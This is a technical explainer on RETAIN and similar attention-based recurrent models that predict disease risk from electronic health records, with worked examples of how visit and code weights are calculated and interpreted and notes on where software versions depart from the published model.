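# Attention-based recurrent models for electronic health records: how visits and medical codes are weighted, and what the weights explain

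## What does the model read, and why is an ordinary recurrent network hard to interpret?

Attention-based recurrent models for electronic health records are neural networks that estimate a patient's risk of a future illness from their past medical visits. They also produce weights, which a clinician or researcher can use to calculate how much each visit, and each diagnosis or drug in it, added to the estimated risk. The best known is RETAIN, the "reverse time attention" model. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) tested it on records from Sutter Health, a large health system in California, to predict which primary care patients would be diagnosed with heart failure. Medicine already had models that a person could follow, such as logistic regression, and recurrent networks, which were more accurate but much harder to follow. RETAIN was an attempt to make one model both accurate and easy to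 follow.

### A record as zeros and ones

These models treat a health record as a dated sequence of visits. A visit is one encounter with the health system, with one or more medical codes, the standard labels for diagnoses, medications and procedures. Patients in the Sutter data had 54 visits on average, with about three codes at each. The network's input for each visit is a fixed list of all the codes in use, with a 1 for each code present at the visit and a 0 for each code absent. The table shows this encoding for an invented patient and a list of only five codes.

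| Visit | Hypertension | Diabetes | Heart valve disease | Cardiac dysrhythmia | Anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 March) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (19 June) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (2 November) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first visit becomes the vector [1, 1, 0, 0, 0], which doesn't include blood pressure or the severity of the valve disease. The basic form of RETAIN receives the visits in order but without their dates, so it also lacks the time between visits.

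Real coding systems have tens of thousands of entries, so Choi and colleagues grouped the codes before training. They reduced about 14,000 diagnosis codes to 283 groups, about 9,000 procedure codes to 238, and about 151,000 medication codes to 96. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the tool they used for diagnoses. That tool's successor for the newer ICD-10 codes, AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses*, sorts more than 70,000 codes into over 530 categories.

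Codes are often grouped because the originals draw finer distinctions than a risk model usually needs. Pulmonary tuberculosis alone has 70 subcodes in the older ICD-9 system. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015), in *Doctor AI*, an earlier recurrent model from the same research group, argued that it is enough to warn a doctor that the patient probably has pulmonary tuberculosis. Very rare codes also give the training procedure little to learn from. However, grouping limits any later explanation to the group as a whole. If one group covers two conditions with different prognoses, neither the model nor a person reading its weights can tell them apart. *PredictPTB* (AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel, 2022), a simplified relative of RETAIN for predicting preterm birth, used 27,100 distinct codes instead of grouping them. The network treats a group like any other code, with one position in the vector.

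### Embeddings

When codes are represented as a list of zeros and ones, every code is equally different from every other. Fiorini, Hajati and colleagues (2019) met this problem with insurance claims in *Predicting diabetes second-line therapy initiation in the Australian population*. Items 23 and 5020 both stand for a visit to a general practitioner, and differ only in that 5020 is for after-hours visits. The usual remedy is an embedding, a vector of numbers for each code that the network learns during training. Codes with similar implications can then end up with similar numbers. In the embeddings that Choi and colleagues trained for Doctor AI, hypertension, obesity and high blood lipids were close together, and away from pneumonia and bronchitis.

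RETAIN computes the embedding of visit $i$ as

$$v_i = W_{emb}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of zeros and ones, and $W_{emb}$ is a matrix with one column per code. The multiplication picks out the columns of the codes present and adds them up. RETAIN's heart failure model used 128 numbers per code, but this example uses two. If hypertension has the embedding (0.4, −0.1) and diabetes has (0.3, 0.2), the first visit in the table has their sum, (0.7, 0.1), as its embedding. Because the visit embedding is a sum, we can see how much each code contributes to it.

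### Log-odds, and a model that is easy to read

The model's final output is a probability, but the additions that lead to it take place on a different scale. If the probability of heart failure is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A risk of 25% means odds of one to three and log-odds of about −1.1. The sigmoid function makes the return journey, from log-odds $s$ to probability:

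$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Log-odds can take any value, so a model can add any number of positive and negative amounts and the total still converts to a valid probability. But the effect of a given amount on the risk depends on the starting value. Adding 1 to log-odds of −3 raises the risk from 4.7% to 11.9%, while adding 1 to log-odds of 0 raises it from 50% to 73%.

Logistic regression does nothing more than this. In the version that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, the inputs are counts of each code over the patient's whole record, which they rescaled to a common range. Leaving the rescaling aside, the formula is

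$$s = b + \sum_k w_k n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of times code $k$ appears, $w_k$ is its learned coefficient and $b$ is a constant. The invented patient has hypertension twice. With a coefficient of 0.3, hypertension adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and nothing else in the record can change that figure.

The counts leave out the order of visits. Swapping the first and third visits in the table changes none of the counts, so the predicted risk stays the same. Yet in one order the patient has just developed valve disease and an irregular heartbeat, and in the other the patient had them months ago and has since come in only about blood pressure and diabetes. The count-based model was also somewhat less accurate in the heart failure comparison.

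### The gated recurrent unit

A recurrent network keeps the order by processing visits one at a time and carrying a running state, a vector $h$, from each visit to the next. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common form of it. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the GRU for translating text, and Doctor AI applied it to medical visits. At visit $t$ the unit takes the visit's embedding $v_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$, and first computes two gates. With constant terms omitted, the reset gate is

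$$r_t = \sigma(W_r v_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

In words: multiply the new visit's embedding by one learned matrix and the old state by another, add the results, and use the sigmoid to squeeze every entry to between 0 and 1. The update gate follows the same recipe with matrices of its own:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z v_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

The unit then forms a candidate for the new state:

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W v_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

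The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. Where the reset gate is near 0, the old state drops out and the candidate depends on the new visit alone. Last comes the new state itself:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\odot \tilde h_t$$

The update gate sets how much of each entry in the new state comes from its old value and how much from the candidate. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to the mixing valve on a hot and cold tap. If an entry was 0.8 and the candidate is −0.2, an update gate of 0.9 gives 0.70, close to the old value, while a gate of 0.1 gives −0.10, close to the candidate. Every entry has its own gates, so some entries can follow recent events while others keep information from years earlier.

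A plain recurrent network multiplies the final state by a set of coefficients and passes the result through the sigmoid to get the risk. No term in that sum belongs to hypertension alone, so the network has no equivalent of the 0.6 that logistic regression gave for it. The code's embedding entered the state at the first visit, and at each of the next two visits the gates scaled that state by amounts that depended on the new visit's codes. A different drug in November would change how much information from March remains in the state. The effect of hypertension therefore has no fixed size and depends on the rest of the record.

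### Standard attention

Attention looks like a way out, although its inventors had another purpose in mind. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, were working on translation systems that had to compress a whole sentence into one vector and did badly on long sentences. Their solution was to keep the state at every position, now usually called a hidden state, and let the network choose among them. In a medical model with one prediction to make, the procedure is short. A recurrent network turns the visits into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. A small additional network gives each state a score $e_i$. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

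$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted sum of the states is the context vector, from which the network makes its prediction:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Each visit now has a single weight, which may seem to measure the visit's importance. In *Dipole*, Ma, You and colleagues (2017) interpreted the weights this way for a model trained on US Medicaid claims. For one example patient, the second to fifth visits had weights of 0.2386, 0.0824, 0.3028 and 0.3762, and the model correctly predicted hypertensive heart disease and diabetes at the sixth. From these weights, they concluded that the second, fourth and fifth visits contributed significantly. This is plausible, since those visits held the codes for hypertension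 (second and fourth) and diabetes (fifth).

The architecture supports this interpretation less than the story suggests. The four weights apply to the hidden states of visits one to four, but Ma and colleagues assign each weight to the following visit because they treat a hidden state as an estimate of the next visit. Dipole also feeds the most recent hidden state directly into the prediction, alongside the context vector, and the attention weights don't measure this direct contribution.

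### Why a weight on a state is not a weight on a visit

Even without those complications the reading would be unsafe, because a hidden state already contains other visits. A stripped-down network makes this concrete. Let each state be the average of the previous state and the new visit's embedding, starting from $h_1 = v_1$. Then

$$h_2 = \tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2, \qquad h_3 = \tfrac14 v_1 + \tfrac14 v_2 + \tfrac12 v_3$$

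Suppose the softmax gives the three states weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Anyone reading the weights would say that the first visit hardly matters. But the context vector works out as

$$c = 0.375\,v_1 + 0.275\,v_2 + 0.35\,v_3$$

and the visit with the smallest weight has the largest share. In a real GRU the proportions differ from entry to entry and from patient to patient, and they pass through tanh on the way, so nobody can write the shares down like this. Dipole's network also runs in both directions, which puts later visits into the earlier states as well.

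Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledged this mixing, writing that each state "contains information about the whole input sequence", with a strong focus on the words nearby. That focus is the best argument for treating the weight on a state as a weight on the visit, which is approximately right if the state consists mostly of information from its own visit. How far this is true has to be measured, and most of the measurements have been made on text.

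Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied attention over LSTMs, which are older and more complex recurrent networks than GRUs. They calculated what the model would predict if all the attention fell on a single word's state. In a sentence from a film review, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the full model. Averaged over words, the probability was 0.887 for sorting news articles by topic, where 0.5 would mean undecided. It was only 0.568 for identifying the type of anemia from hospital discharge summaries. Information had spread much less evenly through those notes, which were almost 2,000 words long, compared with about 30 for the news items.

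A second measurement is less favorable for medical text. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports how closely the hidden states of one document point in the same direction, using the average cosine between each state and their mean. On MIMIC discharge notes, which are de-identified hospital records from Boston, the average was 0.46 for an anemia task and 0.61 for a diabetes task, compared with 0.02 for random vectors in the same space. The more alike the states are, the less it matters how the weights divide among them, and if the states were identical, every set of weights would give the same context vector. Both measurements concern words rather than visits, so the numbers don't apply directly to a model like Dipole, but any network that carries a state forward will mix its inputs to some degree. Transformers have no running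 state but also mix their inputs. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that a word's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after one layer.

In standard attention, a recurrent network produces the vectors and a simple network produces the weights. RETAIN reverses these roles in what Choi and colleagues call an "inverted architecture". Its vectors are plain visit embeddings, each a sum over that visit's own codes, and two recurrent networks produce only the weights. The weight on the March visit therefore multiplies a vector built only from the hypertension and diabetes codes recorded in March. The June and November visits still affect the prediction through their own embeddings and through the size of the March weight.

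## How do two backward-running networks produce the weights?

RETAIN calculates a risk score in five steps. It turns each visit into an embedding, gives the visit a single weight, gives each coordinate of the embedding its own weight, adds up the weighted embeddings, and converts the total into a probability. Only the second and third steps use recurrent networks, one for each step, and both networks process the patient's visits from latest to first.

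### The five steps

For a patient with $i$ visits so far, step 1 computes an embedding $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$ for each visit $j$. In the heart failure model of Choi and colleagues, $x_j$ has 615 entries, one for each code group that occurred in the data. The matrix $W_{emb}$ has 128 rows and 615 columns, so $v_j$ has $m = 128$ entries. Choi and colleagues mention that a small multilayer network could replace the matrix. But then a visit's embedding would no longer be the plain sum of its codes' embeddings, and dividing the visit's effect among its codes would require another method.

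Step 2 produces the visit weights, written α. A GRU processes the embeddings from last to first and has a state $g_j$ at each visit. A learned vector $w_\alpha$ and a constant $b_\alpha$ turn each state into a raw score, and a softmax turns the raw scores into the visit weights:

$$g_i, g_{i-1}, \dots, g_1 = \mathrm{GRU}_\alpha(v_i, v_{i-1}, \dots, v_1)$$

$$e_j = w_\alpha^\top g_j + b_\alpha, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{e_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{e_k}}$$

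Step 3 runs a second GRU, with learned parameters of its own, over the same backward sequence:

$$h_i, h_{i-1}, \dots, h_1 = \mathrm{GRU}_\beta(v_i, v_{i-1}, \dots, v_1)$$

A learned matrix $W_\beta$, a vector of constants $b_\beta$ and a tanh then turn the state at each visit into a vector of weights:

$$\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

If $g_j$ has $p$ entries and $h_j$ has $q$, then $w_\alpha$ has $p$ entries and $W_\beta$ is an $m \times q$ matrix. The heart failure model used 128 for $m$, $p$ and $q, so each $\beta_j$ has 128 entries, all between −1 and 1. These are the coordinate weights, and each rescales one coordinate of the visit's embedding. Choi and colleagues call them "variable-level attention", which is a little misleading, because no entry of $\beta_j$ belongs to a particular code. The model has 615 codes and only 128 coordinates, and every code has a value in every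 coordinate.

Step 4 combines the three ingredients into the context vector:

$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

For a single coordinate $k$, this means multiplying three numbers for each visit, $\alpha_j \times \beta_{j,k} \times v_{j,k}$, and adding the products over the visits.

Step 5 is the output layer. In the general form, which predicts $s$ outcomes at once, it multiplies $c$ by an $s \times m$ matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a softmax. Heart failure is one yes-or-no outcome, so a vector $w$ of 128 numbers, one constant $b$ and the sigmoid are enough:

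$$p = \sigma(w^\top c + b)$$

The following table shows Steps 2 to 4 for the invented patient with visits in March, June and November. Each embedding has two numbers, and the raw scores and β values are also invented.

| Visit | Embedding $v$ | Raw score $e$ | α | β | $\alpha\,\beta \odot v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March) | (0.7, 0.1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.084, −0.005) |
| 2 (June) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0 | 0.09 | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.004, −0.003) |
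| 3 (November) | (0.4, 1.0) | 2 | 0.67 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.214, 0.402) |

The last column adds up to a context vector of about (0.30, 0.39). With $w = (1.5, 2)$ and $b = -2.5$, the log-odds are $0.45 + 0.78 - 2.5 = -1.27$, a risk of about 22%.

α comes from a softmax and β from a tanh. The softmax gives each visit a positive share of a fixed total, so α can make a visit count for more or less but can't reverse its effect. A tanh can be negative, so β can turn a coordinate that usually raises the risk into one that lowers it. If β is close to zero in every coordinate, the visit adds almost nothing, however large its α is. Choi and colleagues' rule of finding the important visits by looking for the largest α is therefore only a rough guide.

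The fixed total also makes RETAIN behave differently from a model that counts codes. If a patient has ten identical visits with the same β, the ten values of α still sum to 1, so the context vector is the same as for a single visit, whereas logistic regression on counts would add the coefficient ten times. RETAIN can still respond to repetition, because the second network can produce a different β at each repeat, but each coordinate of the context vector is at most the largest value any visit has there after multiplication by β.

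Choi and colleagues describe the design as delegating "a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility" to the weights, and the parameter counts support this description. With GRUs of the stated sizes, the parts that generate α and β have about 213,000 parameters, the embedding matrix has about 79,000, and the output layer has 129. Nearly all the nonlinear calculation goes into producing the weights, and the rest of the model computes a sum.

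### Training

All five steps are differentiable, so one training procedure adjusts them together. The loss is the cross-entropy between the predictions and what happened to the patients. For the prediction made after a single visit, with $s$ possible outcomes, it is

$$\ell = -\sum_{d=1}^{s}\big[\,y_d \ln \hat y_d + (1-y_d)\ln(1-\hat y_d)\,\big]$$

Here $y_d$ is 1 if outcome $d$ occurred and 0 if it did not, and $\hat y_d$ is its predicted probability. The full loss averages $\ell$ over each patient's visits and then over all patients, so that patients with long records do not dominate. The heart failure task has one prediction and one outcome per patient, so each patient contributes a single term. If the invented patient with a risk of 22% develops heart failure, the loss for that patient is $-\ln 0.22$, or about 1.51. If the patient does not, the loss is $-\ln 0.78$, or about 0.25.

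Choi and colleagues also used two common safeguards against overfitting. During training, they randomly set 60% of the entries in the visit embeddings and in the context vector to zero, and they penalized large parameters everywhere except inside the two recurrent networks. Training favors α and β that lead to good predictions, and no part of the loss measures whether a doctor would find those weights sensible.

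### Why the networks run backward

Choi and colleagues run the networks backward partly by analogy with doctors, who usually start with a patient's most recent records and go back in time. The analogy is not evidence that a network predicts better this way, but they also give two computational arguments for the reverse order.

One reason to run the networks backward applies to a model that makes a new prediction after every visit. If the networks ran forward, the raw score $e_1$ and the vector $\beta_1$ for a first visit in March would depend only on the March codes, so they would stay the same in June and November. Choi and colleagues give only the first visit as an example, but no visit's raw score or β could change after a forward-running network had processed it. Its α would still shrink as new visits entered the softmax, but the ratio between the March and June weights would stay fixed.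 Networks that run backward process the November codes before the March codes, so the weight on an old hypertension code can depend on whether the November visit recorded valve disease or a broken wrist.

In the heart failure test, the model makes a single prediction at the end of each record, so the weights can't change from one prediction to the next. Reading the visits backward still matters because it lets newer visits influence the weights on older ones.

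The other argument is about numerical stability. Recent visits often deserve more weight, and in forward order the raw scores would have to keep rising from one visit to the next, which Choi and colleagues say is unstable for long sequences. They don't work out why, but the reason is probably that the raw scores are bounded, because the entries of a GRU's state always lie between −1 and 1. For each visit to have twice the weight of the one before, the raw score must rise by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, every time, or about 37 over the 54 visits of an average patient. A forward-running network has no information about how many visits remain. If its scores reach the upper limit early, all later visits get the same weight, though these are the ones that should stand out. A backward-running network starts with the latest visit and can give it a high score immediately. Its scores may reach the lower limit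 after 20 visits, but by then the weights are about a millionth of the first one, so differences among the remaining visits hardly matter.

This is plausible for long records of varying length, but Choi and colleagues did not train a forward-running RETAIN for comparison. Their closest comparison is between two simpler models with visit weights only. One generated the weights with a small non-recurrent network and had an AUC of 0.8624. The other used a backward-running recurrent network and had an AUC of 0.8717. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops heart failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't.) The difference is about as large as the standard deviation of either figure, 0.008. Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the direction was responsible, because it could have come from using a recurrent network at all.

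De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to forecast the blood glucose of 12 people with diabetes 30 minutes ahead. Running the networks backward did not seem to work better than running them forward, so they used the forward order and suggested that the direction should depend on the task. The forward-running model still favored recent information, making no use of signal values more than an hour old. But its input always covered a history of the same length, so the network reached the present after the same number of steps every time, which avoids the problem of an unknown number of remaining visits. The result shows that RETAIN can work without the reversal, but leaves open whether the reversal helps with hospital and clinic records. Among later designs, *TA-RNN* takes α and β from a single forward-running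 network, while *RetainVis* (2018) uses networks that run in both directions.

### What each weight can depend on

The direction of the networks determines which parts of the record can influence which weights. When a backward-running network arrives at visit $j$, it has processed visits $i, i-1, \dots, j$ and nothing earlier. So the raw score $e_j$ and the coordinate weights $\beta_j$ are functions of visit $j$ and the visits after it. Earlier visits can affect $\alpha_j$, but only because their raw scores appear in the denominator of the softmax. That denominator is common to all visits and cancels when we divide one weight by another:

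$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = e^{\,e_j - e_k}$$

The ratio of two visits' weights therefore does not depend on anything that happened before both of them.

We can check this by deleting a visit from the invented record. Without the March visit, the raw scores for June and November are still 0 and 2, and their β vectors don't change. Their visit weights rise from 0.09 and 0.67 to 0.12 and 0.88, but November still has about 7.4 times the weight of June. Deleting the November visit instead could change every raw score and every β in the record, because both networks would then start from June.

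Because the networks run backward, the latest visit's β depends only on that visit's codes. The patient's history can shrink or enlarge the effect of the whole visit through α, but it can't change which of the visit's codes matters most or turn a code that lowers the risk into one that raises it. Suppose a drug is safe for most patients but dangerous for those with an earlier kidney diagnosis. If the drug appears at the latest visit, the kidney diagnosis can't switch the drug's own effect from negative to positive. RETAIN can still learn the combination, because the networks have already read the drug when they reach the older kidney visit, and the drug can alter the weights there. But the extra risk will then appear under the kidney diagnosis. Another reviewer of the paper by Choi and colleagues asked how a model with one contribution per variable could identify interactions between variables.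 RETAIN can use interactions in its predictions, but it assigns their effect to single codes, and when two visits are involved, mostly to codes at the earlier one.

The architecture allows recent visits to get more weight but does not require it, so the model learns any such preference from the data. If training set $w_\alpha$ to zero, every visit would have the same α, and some other values would favor the oldest visits. In their abstract, Choi and colleagues say only that recent visits are "likely to receive higher attention".

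A third reviewer thought that the entire paper rested on the assumption that recent events matter most. The reviewer's counterexample was diabetes, where the risk of complications often depends on how long the patient has had the disease, so the first diagnosis matters more than the latest mention. The objection goes too far as a description of the architecture, because RETAIN can put a large weight on an old visit. But the example does expose a real limitation, because when the networks reach a visit with a diabetes code, they have not yet processed the earlier visits. Neither the raw score nor β can therefore depend on whether this is the first diabetes code or the tenth. A forward-running network would have that information but not the later course of the disease.

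Choi and colleagues also mention sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax that Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so every visit in a long record contributes something. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from the raw scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the rest sum to 1. With the invented patient's scores of 1, 0 and 2, the threshold is 1, so November gets all the weight and March and June get none. This would make explanations shorter, but the effect of a zero weight depends on where the visit falls in the record. A zero weight for March means its codes have no effect on the prediction, because no other visit's raw score or β depends on them. With a zero weight for June, its codes drop out of the sum but still affect the state that produces the March weights.

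### Adding dates

One reviewer objected to the lack of dates in RETAIN's basic form, since patients come in at irregular intervals and an acute illness can produce a cluster of visits with much the same information. An appendix to the paper by Choi and colleagues describes a simple extension. It attaches one more number, $t_j$, to each visit's embedding before the embedding goes into the two recurrent networks:

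$$v_j' = [v_j,\, t_j]$$

The context vector still uses $v_j$ without the date. Time can therefore change how much a visit counts, but it has no term of its own in the sum. If a seven-month gap raises a patient's risk score, the increase will appear as larger positive or smaller negative contributions from the codes on either side of the gap.

For $t_j$, Choi and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of days since the patient's first visit. This raised the AUC by 0.003 with no further tuning, which is less than half the standard deviation they report for RETAIN's AUC. The raw scores and β otherwise ignore earlier visits, but with this input they depend on the date of the first visit, though not on its codes. The number of days between consecutive visits would also work as $t_j$. A third option they list, the number of days until the heart failure diagnosis, is harder to use in practice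 because that date is unknown for a new patient, so it would have to be replaced with the number of days until the prediction.

### Software versions

RETAIN is available in several versions, and they are not all the same model. The code that Choi and colleagues released makes one prediction at the end of each record and can take dates from an optional file. According to the accompanying notes, the general form, which makes a prediction at every visit, would follow later. The notes also explain how to test the model on MIMIC-III by predicting which patients will die. The AUC is above 0.8, but "the interpretations are not super clear", which Choi and colleagues attribute to the data, since only 7,500 patients had more than one hospital stay and most of those had two. For a patient with one visit, α is always 1, regardless of what the network has learned.

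In 2018 the health services company Optum released *RETAIN-Keras*, a rewrite of the model for a newer software library. It accepts numerical inputs such as age and blood pressure, and by default it keeps only a patient's latest 300 visits. Because the networks run backward, dropping the oldest visits doesn't change the raw scores or coordinate weights of the remaining visits, and only rescales their α. More importantly, the default settings force the embeddings and weights to be non-negative. Optum says this improves performance on a range of tasks, but its notes give no figures. With this constraint, no contribution can be negative, so a protective drug can lower the predicted risk only by reducing the weight on other entries.

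PyHealth's version departs further from the published model. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026) describes the current release of this open-source toolkit for clinical deep learning, which includes RETAIN among its ready-made models. The code correctly reverses the visits and runs both networks over them, but then multiplies the resulting weights by the visits in their original order, without reversing the weights back. For the invented patient, the March embedding gets the weights computed from the November codes alone, and the November embedding gets the weights computed last, after all three visits. Only the middle visit of a record with an odd number of visits gets its own weights. An older version of PyHealth's code handles the weights the same way.

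Training can adapt to this arrangement, so the predictions may still be accurate. But it reverses much of the dependence described above. The weights on the oldest visit no longer depend on that visit's codes, while the weights on the latest visit can depend on the whole history. The usual check on an explanation, that the contributions add up to the log-odds, would not reveal the problem because they add up whichever weights the code uses.

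The same code also mishandles padding. To process several patients together, PyHealth adds empty visits to the shorter records until all have the same length, and its softmax includes them. The empty visits add nothing to the context vector, but they reduce the weight left for the real visits. If PyHealth pads the invented patient's three visits to ten and $b_\alpha$ is zero, each empty visit has a raw score of 0. The real visits then share about 61% of the weight, and, leaving the ordering problem aside, the risk falls from 22% to about 15%. A patient's risk score can therefore depend on which other patients are in the same batch.

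PyHealth also gives each type of code its own pair of recurrent networks. If a user supplies diagnoses, procedures and drugs separately, each visit has three values of α, and the final layer computes the log-odds by adding one score for each type. A drug therefore cannot change the weight on a diagnosis, even at the same visit, although it can in the published model.

An early implementation for the same toolkit departs from the paper in another way. *Source code for pyhealth.models.sequence.retain*, by Qiao, makes predictions at every visit but runs each recurrent network only once over the whole record. It reuses the raw scores and β for all of the predictions, whereas Choi and colleagues generate new ones each time. Running the networks once saves a lot of computation, but they process the visits in reverse order, starting with the last. A prediction for June therefore uses weights that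 depend on codes that were not recorded until November.

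## How is one code's contribution calculated?

After RETAIN's two recurrent networks produce α and β for a patient, the model only multiplies and adds until the final sigmoid. The log-odds are therefore the sum of a constant and one amount for each code at each visit. Choi and colleagues call this amount the code's contribution and write it as ω.

### Splitting the log-odds

The derivation starts from the output layer for a single outcome, before the sigmoid:

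$$s = w^\top c + b$$

The context vector $c$ is the weighted sum of the visit embeddings, so we can write it out in full:

$$s = w^\top \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j\Big) + b$$

Each visit embedding is itself a sum over codes. Let $u_k$ be the embedding of code $k$, which is column $k$ of $W_{emb}$, and let $x_{j,k}$ be 1 if the code is present at visit $j$ and 0 if it is absent. Then

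$$v_j = \sum_k x_{j,k}\, u_k$$

Multiplying this sum by β, by α and by the output weights gives the same result as multiplying each code's embedding by them and adding up afterwards. Both sums can therefore move to the front:

$$s = b + \sum_j \sum_k \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot u_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

Every term in the double sum belongs to one code at one visit, and that term is the code's contribution:

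$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot u_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

The contribution of a code that is present is α times the sum of the products of matching entries in the code's embedding, β and $w$. An absent code has a contribution of zero. Its absence can still affect the prediction, because α and β depend on which codes are present, but no separate term represents that effect.

The contributions add up exactly to the log-odds minus the intercept $b$, with no remainder:

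$$\sum_j \sum_k \omega_{j,k} = s - b$$

The intercept is the log-odds that the model gives to a record with no codes in it, since all the embeddings are then zero.

We can also add up the contributions in smaller groups. The sum over the codes at one visit is the visit's contribution:

$$\sum_k \omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot v_j)$$

*RetainVis* uses this sum to show how much each visit matters. It also adds up each code's contributions over all of a patient's visits, giving 1,400 totals, one for each code in its data. Its model has no intercept, so these totals add up to the log-odds, and a record without codes would have a predicted risk of 50%.

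The formula resembles logistic regression, and De Bois and colleagues describe RETAIN's prediction as a linear combination of its inputs. The prediction is linear only for a single patient, once α and β have been computed. Logistic regression gives hypertension the same coefficient for everyone, whereas its coefficient in RETAIN, $\alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot u_k)$, changes from patient to patient and from visit to visit. Choi and colleagues define ω with α and β held fixed, but removing a code from the record can change both, so the log-odds may not change by exactly ω.

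If the model predicts several outcomes at once, each outcome has its own row of output weights, so a code makes a separate contribution to each outcome's score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same number to every score therefore changes none of the probabilities. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this among the changes to a network that don't affect its output. A code that contributes 0.5 to every outcome's score doesn't change the prediction, and a positive contribution to one outcome means little until we compare it with the code's contributions to the others. This problem doesn't arise when heart failure is the only outcome and the model ends with a sigmoid.

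### A worked example

Suppose a patient has one visit for a skin disorder, then another with codes for cardiac dysrhythmia and heart valve disease. The embeddings have two coordinates, the output weights are $w = (2, 1)$, and the intercept is −3. These numbers are invented.

| Visit | Code | Embedding $u$ | α | β | $\beta \odot u$ | $w^\top(\beta \odot u)$ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin disorder | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.1, −0.5) | (0.05, −0.20) | −0.10 | −0.02 |
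| 2 | Dysrhythmia | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.8 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.20) | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Valve disease | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.8 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.45, −0.20) | 0.70 | 0.56 |

For dysrhythmia, multiplying the embedding by β gives (0.90, 0.20). The output weights turn this into 2 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.20 = 2.00, and multiplying by the visit's α of 0.8 gives a contribution of 1.60.

The three contributions add up to 2.14, with −0.02 from the first visit and 2.16 from the second. Adding the intercept gives log-odds of −0.86, which the sigmoid converts to a risk of 29.7%.

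RETAIN itself adds up the codes in each visit before it applies the weights. The visit embeddings are (0.5, 0.4) and (1.5, 0), and their weighted sum is the context vector (1.09, −0.04). The log-odds are then 2 × 1.09 − 0.04 − 3 = −0.86, the same result as before.

The 0.4 from dysrhythmia and the −0.4 from valve disease cancel, so the second coordinate of the second visit's embedding is zero. That coordinate has no effect on the visit's contribution, but it adds 0.16 to dysrhythmia's contribution and subtracts 0.16 from valve disease's.

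Each code's contribution is added to the log-odds, so it multiplies the odds. Dysrhythmia's contribution of 1.60 multiplies them by $e^{1.60}$, or about 4.95. Valve disease multiplies them by 1.75, and the skin disorder by 0.98. The intercept alone gives odds of about 0.050, and the three factors bring them to 0.423, which is the same risk of 29.7%. A code multiplies the odds by the same factor in any order, but the percentage points it adds to the risk depend on the order. Starting from the intercept, dysrhythmia raises the risk by 15 points if we add it first, and by 22 points if we add it after valve disease.

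The example also shows how much a code's contribution depends on its visit. With the second visit's α and β, the skin disorder would contribute 0.88 instead of −0.02, although its embedding is the same. This variation is limited because α is never more than 1 and the entries of β lie between −1 and 1. In this model, a single occurrence of skin disorder can't move the log-odds by more than 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4 in either direction, whatever else is in the record. For dysrhythmia the limit is 2.4.

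### What α leaves out

α is only a rough guide to the important visits, because a visit's contribution is α multiplied by a second number, $w^\top(\beta_j \odot v_j)$. In the example, this number is −0.10 for the first visit and 2.70 for the second. If the values of α were the other way round, the first visit would have 80% of the weight and contribute −0.08, while the second would have 20% and contribute 0.54.

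α is also always positive, so it can't show whether a visit raises or lowers the risk. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analyzed a simple text classifier in which, as in RETAIN, the attention weights multiply plain embeddings. Its output is a sum of attention weights multiplied by what they call polarity scores, and only the polarity scores have a sign. They also worked out how the weights develop during training. With suitable settings, words that strongly indicate either label tend to get more attention than neutral words. A large weight then marks a word as strong evidence, but not for which label. Their classifier scores each word separately, whereas RETAIN's networks also take later visits into account, so RETAIN may not learn in the same way. But its α has the same limitation.

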